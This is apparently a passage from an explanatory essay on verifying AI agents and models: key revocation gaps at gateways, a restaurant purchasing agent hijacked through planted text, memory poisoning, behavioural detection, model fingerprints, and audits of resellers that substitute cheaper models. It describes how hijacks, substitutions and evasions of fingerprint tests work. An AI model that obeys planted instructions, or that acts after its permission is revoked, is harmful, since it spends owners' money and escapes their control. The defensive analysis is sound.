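| Somebody copies the key | A counter in the signatures that fails to rise, because two holders are using it | Move the new key into hardware |
| The model or its software changes | A hash of the weights and software that no longer matches the registered one | Approve the new version or restore the old |
| The agent's standing instructions change | A hash of the instructions | Restore the approved text |
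| Planted text takes over a session | Requests outside the mandate or unusual actions | End the session and discard its contents |
| Somebody poisons the agent's memory | Possibly nothing until the agent acts on it | Erase the memory or restore an earlier copy |

Poisoned memory is the awkward case because it leaves the agent's weights, software and instructions unchanged, so their hashes still match. Cancelling the key stops the agent temporarily, but if it gets a new key and keeps its old memory, it will resume doing the wrong thing.

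Most changes to an agent's model are ordinary upgrades, so if every change cancels the agent's key, owners will learn to approve new versions without checking them. Owners who rent a model over the internet usually cannot compute a hash of its weights, so they have to rely on the provider to tell them when it has changed.

### Why a cancelled key can keep working

Agents often reach their tools through gateways, programs that check permission before passing on a request. To save time, a gateway stores permissions it has already checked, so revoking a key requires notifying every gateway that has stored its permissions, as well as updating the issuer's database.

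*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver. The receiver stores the order, the gateways apply it, and the agent's actions stop having any effect. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden action has gone through during a set period.

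The researchers tested what happens when the process stops at the fourth stage. Two receivers each passed orders to four gateways, and they cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still accepted the order, stored it and reported success. Of 225 requests, 112 went to its gateways, which let them all through. When the link worked, no requests got through. Every repetition gave the same result, on two separately built sets of machines.

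The share is about half because the researchers deliberately disconnected half the gateways. The experiment shows that a success message can be wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. In a further test, a live agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With the link down, it made 145 changes to files and databases that it no longer had permission to make, and with the link working, it made none.

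A gateway could refuse every request when it has not received a message from the issuer recently, but then an ordinary network fault would lock out legitimate agents. Short-lived keys are a simpler protection because they expire without a message. A gateway that never receives the order to revoke a key will still refuse it after it expires, provided the gateway checks the expiry date and its clock is right.

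### A purchasing agent under somebody else's control

Suppose a restaurant chain has an agent that buys supplies from three wholesalers. Its mandate allows orders of up to $200, and its key lasts 15 minutes before the authenticator renews it. At 10:00 an intruder takes control of the agent with planted text and has it order $200 of goods every minute. Staff notice at 10:20.

The chain cancels the key and the issuer stops renewing it. Two wholesalers immediately refuse further orders. The third never receives the cancellation, but the key expires at 10:30 because it was last renewed at 10:15. By then the intruder has placed 20 orders before the discovery and ten after it, worth $6,000. The wholesalers can list every order signed with that key since 10:00 and hold the deliveries. Staff erase the agent's memory of the session, check its instructions and sign a new mandate. The agent then goes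 back to work on the same model, and the wholesalers' other customers notice no change.

Now suppose the wholesalers recognise the agent by its behaviour. The intruder is steering the same model in the same harness, so the agent's behaviour still matches. When the chain calls at 10:20, a wholesaler can block that pattern of behaviour, but if 200 of its customers use the same software, this also blocks the other 199.

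The wholesaler could instead remove the pattern from the chain's account and ask the chain to use a different model. It would then need some other route, such as a phone call or a key, to confirm that the new pattern belongs to the chain. The intruder could rent the new model too. The wholesaler also cannot be sure that the earlier orders came from the chain's own agent, because anybody with the same software could have placed them.

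Recovery is better with a key. But the key did not shorten the first 20 minutes, when the intruder ran up $4,000 of the $6,000. A lower daily limit, a rule that somebody must approve unusual orders, or noticing sooner would have helped.

### Behaviour as the alarm, keys as the proof

The middle view is to use keys to establish who an agent is and behaviour to decide when to doubt that identity. Otsuka and colleagues recommend making the detection of unusual behaviour part of credential checks, so that a hijacked agent loses its key instead of continuing with a valid one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that combines a hash of the model, a record of the agent's performance over time, a cryptographic identity and a signed link to a responsible person. If somebody secretly swaps the model, the agent's performance should stop matching its registered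 record, even though the key is still valid.

This division of labour is sensible, but the alarm has to monitor the right behaviour. A model fingerprint can catch a thief who uses a copied key with different software, but it would probably miss the intruder in the restaurant example, who never changed the software. On one of the decoys in the honeypot study, recognition from wording was right 54% of the time whether or not the classifier had seen that kind of attack before. A signal that stays the same when an agent's goal changes can help identify the model but can't reveal a hijack. To detect one, a wholesaler would have to monitor what the agent buys, how much and where the goods are going.

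False alarms make it impractical to cancel an agent's key whenever its behaviour looks wrong. Yan and colleagues tested their method on visitors whose models might not be in the database. With 20 known models and five unknown, it caught 89.9% of the unknown ones when set to reject about 5% of known models by mistake, and 79.7% when set to reject about 1%. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and one session in 10,000 is a real impostor. At the 5% setting, it would get about 50 false alarms a day and one impostor every ten days, or about 500 false alarms per impostor. Cancelling a key at every alarm would repeatedly interrupt the company's work. It would be better for an alarm to pause the session and ask the owner to approve the next order, with cancellation left for cases where a check fails.

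The case for recognising agents by behaviour would be stronger if individual agents turned out to have stable habits of their own, perhaps from their memories or their owners' instructions. Researchers could test this by following several hundred agents with known owners for a year, including many that share a model and a harness. They would measure how often behavioural recognition confuses two owners' agents and how often it fails to recognise the same agent after an upgrade. NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 for face matchers would be a natural benchmark for the first rate.

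The test would also need to include attempts at impersonation. Existing studies cover delays, fixed instructions and false names, which are all ways to hide a model. None of them measured how well one model can pass for another when its operator knows the target's habits. Yan and colleagues discuss agents that deliberately give misleading answers and suggest mixing in genuine puzzles, but they did not test this suggestion.

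The same trial should test keys separately. The researchers would cancel some keys without warning and record when each service last accepted a request made with a cancelled key, since Liu and colleagues have shown that this cannot be determined from the issuer's log.

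## Can a fingerprint prove which model it is?

An agent's key shows a wholesaler whose agent is calling, but not which model the agent runs on.

A customer who pays for a named model wants to know whether the service is really running it, and a developer who finds a suspiciously familiar model wants to know whether somebody built it from theirs.

Customers have reason to doubt that they are getting the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They identified 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in detail. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints (addresses where customers reach a particular model), 11 failed a fingerprint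 check. The researchers add that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In the first, an anonymous user posted a large model online, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by a partner company's employee. In the second, the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without crediting its developers, then withdrew it after public criticism. Admissions settled both cases, so fingerprints matter most when nobody admits where a model came from.

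A dishonest service wants its cheap model to pass for an expensive one, much as an impostor uses a photo of somebody else's face, whereas someone with a stolen model wants nobody to recognise it. A trait that cannot be changed therefore helps a developer identify a copied model, even though the same permanence harms a person whose face has been copied.

### Kinds of fingerprint and the access they need

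Xu and colleagues distinguish intrinsic fingerprints, which ordinary training leaves behind, from invasive ones, which a developer adds on purpose. They treat text watermarks as a separate tool for tracing what a model wrote.

| Kind | What a tester needs | Works for a model already released? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the weights | The weights of both models | Yes |
| Characteristic answers to chosen prompts | The original's weights, and a way to question the suspect | Yes |
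| Response implanted by extra training | The secret prompt, and a way to question the suspect | No |
| Text watermark | A sample of text and usually a detection key | Only for text written afterwards |

A text watermark is a slight bias in word choice that a detector can find. The bias often comes from the software that picks each next word, not from the model's weights, so someone who steals the weights can produce unmarked text by running them with other software. Some developers train the bias into the weights, so a copy has it too.

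### Comparing the weights

A direct comparison of two models' weights is easy to defeat, because different weights can produce the same outputs. If a model multiplies two stored numbers, 3 and 4, replacing them with 6 and 2 gives the same product. Whole matrices can be changed in the same way, so a copy can have very different weights from the original and still give identical answers. Separately trained face networks pose a similar problem, because their templates differ mainly by a rotation.

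*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) computes a fingerprint from quantities that such changes do not alter. It takes two matrices from the attention mechanism in each of the first eight layers, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one, and multiplies them together in two ways. It keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input. This gives 4,096 numbers per model. After scaling, the distance between two models is the sum of the differences between these numbers, and a distance below 24 counts as evidence that one model was derived from the other.

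| Suspect model | Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B | 0.8 |
| Llemma-7B, after training on 700 billion more tokens | Llama-2-7B | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.0 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, heavily pruned | Llama-2-7B | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, unrelated | Llama-2-7B | 34.5 |

On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, the method was right 99.6% of the time, and it caught 97.9% of derived models at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 99.6% is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on that benchmark, though any threshold from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%. The pruned model in the table passed by a margin of less than one unit. The main failure was a model merged from several others, with only a small share coming from the original.

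The researchers also trained a copy of Llama-2-7B to move its fingerprint towards Qwen's. The copy became useless as a language model, but its fingerprint stayed at a distance of about 53 from Qwen's and 6 from Llama's. The test covered only one pair of models, but the result is good for a developer whose model has been stolen.

A weight fingerprint cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek made three of the tested models by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own R1. Each came within 5 of the Qwen or Llama model it was built on. The method correctly identified these base models, but it could not have identified R1 because the three models contain none of its weights.

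Some other fingerprints compare representations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text, and these produce many false matches. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored every pair among seven models with no common ancestor on a widely used similarity measure. The scores ran from 0.61 to 0.80, although REEF, a well-known method of this type, treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5. One Qwen model scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). A statistical bias also inflated scores in earlier work. With 200 sample texts and 8,192 numbers per text, two sets of random noise scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. The scores for the seven models already include the correction. Tang and colleagues suspect that models trained on similar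 data come to represent it in similar ways, and they propose following how the representation changes from layer to layer instead.

### Asking the suspect questions

Developers can rarely see a suspect model's weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which needs only the suspect model's replies. For each of about 300 pairs of words, the developer searches for a prompt to which the original model replies with one word slightly more often than the other. These preferences form the fingerprint. The tester then gives the suspect model the same prompts and counts how many of its preferences match.

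Unrelated models agree on some of them by chance, so the threshold depends on how unrelated models score. If they agree on 150 of the 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 195.

Hu and colleagues tested five base models against 463 suspect models that had been trained further and 230 that had been compressed. Some services report the probability of each word, which makes the test easier.

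| Access to the suspect | Further-trained copies caught | Compressed copies caught | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

In a text-only test on one of the base models, an older method called TRAP identified 60% of the further-trained copies and wrongly flagged half of the unrelated models. LLMPrint identified 94% of the copies with no false alarms.

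Most of the copies the fingerprint missed had become much worse models. The missed variants of Mistral-7B had lost about 20% on standard benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to that damage rather than to the fingerprint. That explanation is reasonable, but a developer would still want to know about a damaged copy.

Even if a test produces no false alarms on a few hundred unrelated models, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 1%. If a developer checked 100,000 public models at that rate, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, the same problem as in a large face search.

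### Implanted answers that survive disclosure

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. An unrelated model would be unlikely to give that reply, so a match is strong evidence that the model came from the developer's. But to prove ownership in court, the developer has to reveal at least one prompt and its reply. The thief can then train that response away or share the prompt and reply with others who hold copies.

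Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, try to make disclosure harmless by teaching the model a rule instead of a few fixed replies.

1. A registration authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and uses it to build an encoder that scrambles text.
2. The developer trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version.
3. In a dispute, a judge picks a text, scrambles it with the encoder and sends it to the suspect service.
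4. If the reply is close enough to the original text, the judge concludes that the model is a copy. An error-correcting code allows for a thief who edits the replies.
5. In the next dispute, the judge picks a different text.

Across 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters, the judge recognised every copy, including those that had been trained further. When the researchers tried to train away a disclosed reply, the method kept working, while the earlier implanted fingerprints failed within a few rounds. Guessed keys never triggered the response.

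The method lowered the models' scores on a set of language tests. Three of the four models lost between one and three points, but Mistral 7B fell from 64% to 55%, which a developer might not accept. The proof of secrecy also assumes a linear encoder, the kind easiest to work out from examples, and covers only a limited number of observed replies. Everyone also has to trust the judge and the registration authority, who can test any registered model and could leak the means to do so.

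### What a new fingerprint can repair

*iSeal* partly resembles a reissued biometric template, because a secret key determines the fingerprint's form and the owner can choose another key. In a dispute it works more like a passkey, because each test uses a new question and an old answer can't be reused. The owner's options after a leak depend on what has leaked.

| What has leaked | What the developer can do | What remains exposed |
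|---|---|---|
| The prompts of a natural fingerprint | Search for new prompts for the same model | Copies that a thief has already tuned, though new prompts may still catch them |
| One implanted reply | Use a different text under the same key | Little, if *iSeal* works as reported |
| The key to an implanted fingerprint | Train the next release with a new key | Every copy made before then |
| The weights | Train or release another model | The stolen model, which keeps working |

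Hu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the exact prompts can escape detection completely. Attackers who knew the method but not the prompts did much worse, even after tuning their copies against prompts of their own. This suggests that a developer whose prompts leak could make a new set and still catch most copies, but the researchers did not test this. Making a new set would take about 60 hours on one graphics card.

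A fingerprint in the weights offers no such choice, because it changes only if the model does. Nobody can recall weights already on other people's computers. A bank that reissues a face template controls the system that will do the next comparison, but a developer who adds a new fingerprint controls only future releases.

A developer can retire a leaked model and train another, though at great expense, whereas a person can't replace a leaked face. The stolen model also loses value as better models appear. The harm differs too, because someone whose face is copied fears being impersonated, while the developer loses sales to a rival who doesn't pretend to be the developer.

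Accusers can also manipulate a fingerprint test to make an unrelated model look like a copy. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng raised the similarity score that an older fingerprinting method gave two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a design meant to resist such false claims, and reports that it recognised all the copies made with five techniques for reusing a model.

Even a genuine match does not show which model came first. The distance in *SELF* is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model was derived from the other. A developer can answer that question by depositing a dated record of a model when it is finished.

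### Is the service running the model it sells?

A customer of a paid service normally sees only text. Replacing every reply with one from a cheaper model would be risky for the provider, so a careful provider might replace only some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes full from partial replacement and estimates how many questions an audit needs to detect partial replacement.

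Honest services also differ in their temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into each word), how strongly they discourage repetition, and what hidden instructions they add. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to account for these differences.

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and collects the replies.
2. The auditor runs their own copy of the advertised model and scores how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. A score of zero is typical, and the unit is one standard deviation.
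3. The software finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero. This absorbs changes that affect all the replies, such as a provider's settings.
4. It counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

If the scores followed a bell curve, about one genuine reply in 740 would score above 3, so 200 genuine replies would usually include none that high. If a substitute model wrote 20 of the 200, only a few such scores would be enough to make it stand out.

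The audit's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised. When one request in ten went to a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics card.

The audit performed worst when an older Qwen model stood in for a newer one of the same size. It detected the substitution 69% of the time under ordinary use when one company served the older model, but never when the model's own developer served it, even with 400 requests. The only difference was who ran the model, so a provider's settings can hide a substitution as well as cause harmless anomalies.

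A customer who ran monthly audits of the honest endpoint with the highest false alarm rate would have a 58% chance of at least one false accusation within a year, if the audits were independent. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on most of the expensive models that customers worry about.

To check a closed model, an auditor has to compare the service's replies with replies from an official source. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*. The tasks they set reveal whether the model checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the instructions contradict the tests. Among 24 known models, they identified the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent program. When the service might be running a model missing from their records, balanced accuracy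 fell to about 80%, where guessing would score 50%. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose, and told apart the models in all 630 pairs it tested. That figure only measures detection, so a buyer also needs to know how often the method raises false alarms on honest services.

A provider can also tune a weaker model to pass as a stronger one on several fingerprint tests, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, although their mathematics suggests that the weaker model could not imitate the stronger one on every possible question. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on outputs are often not robust to realistic substitution, and that many stronger checks need access to the model's internals or the provider's cooperation.

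### Signed records and attestation

Sceptics about fingerprints prefer to rely on signatures. A developer can sign a hash of a model's weights file, and anyone who downloads the file can then check that nobody has changed it. If the signing key leaks, the developer can revoke it and sign the same file with a new key, without changing the model.

A signature proves that a model file is the one the developer signed, but not that the developer trained the model or did so honestly. Anyone relying on the signature also has to trust that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it.

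A customer of an online service never receives the model file, so the service has to provide an attestation instead. In a typical design, a secure chip records a hash of the software and weights that the server loads, then signs that record together with a random number from the customer. The customer's software compares the record with reference values, which are the hashes the genuine model should produce. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes the standard formats for these parts, including the trust anchors, which are the keys a checker accepts as its starting point. It also reports a fault in the step where open-source checking software should confirm that the evidence is fresh and not a recording of an earlier answer.

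The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever publishes the reference values, and the software that checks them, but no longer has to rely on the service's claim about which model it runs. That is a large improvement for someone buying from an anonymous reseller.

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. Many customers reach models through a router, a service that passes requests to several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router's code in a sealed part of the processor and having it forward every request and reply unchanged. If the code rewrote them, the attestation would prove that the code had run, but not that the customer's exact request had reached the provider. Even a router that forwards everything unchanged cannot prove which model the provider used. *TrustedARI* (2026) instead uses cryptographic records of the exchange.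 It explains that older systems of this kind can prove a fact about a small part of a reply, but that proving an entire conversation would take too many computing resources.

None of this helps a developer whose model has been copied without permission. Whoever copied it will not sign or attest to its origin, and one round of further training changes the file's hash. A missing signature doesn't prove copying, because many honest people publish unsigned models. Signed records can show who had a model first, but only a fingerprint can link it to the copy.

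### Choosing for each question

For paid services, the choice between audits and attestation depends on how well audits work against a provider who expects them. A trial would need some honest services with unusual settings and some that secretly send a tenth of their requests to a cheaper model. The cheating providers should know the audit method but not the specific questions. If auditors still caught most of them while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the honest services, customers could check a provider without its help. If the cheating providers escaped detection, large customers should require attestation in their contracts. The trial should also swap the weights on an attested server to see whether the customer's software detects the change.

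Attestation is not an option for derived models, which leaves a choice between kinds of fingerprint. Zhang, Xu and Zheng sensibly suggest questioning the suspect model first and, if its answers raise suspicion, having a trusted examiner compare both sets of weights. A court would want to know how often that comparison leads to a false accusation. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, examiners would need about 30,000 comparisons of unrelated models without an error. About 250 independently trained models would supply that many pairs, although pairs that share a model are not fully independent. The collection should include models trained on nearly the same data, because these are the most likely to look related when they are not. The accusers should be free to choose their own test questions.
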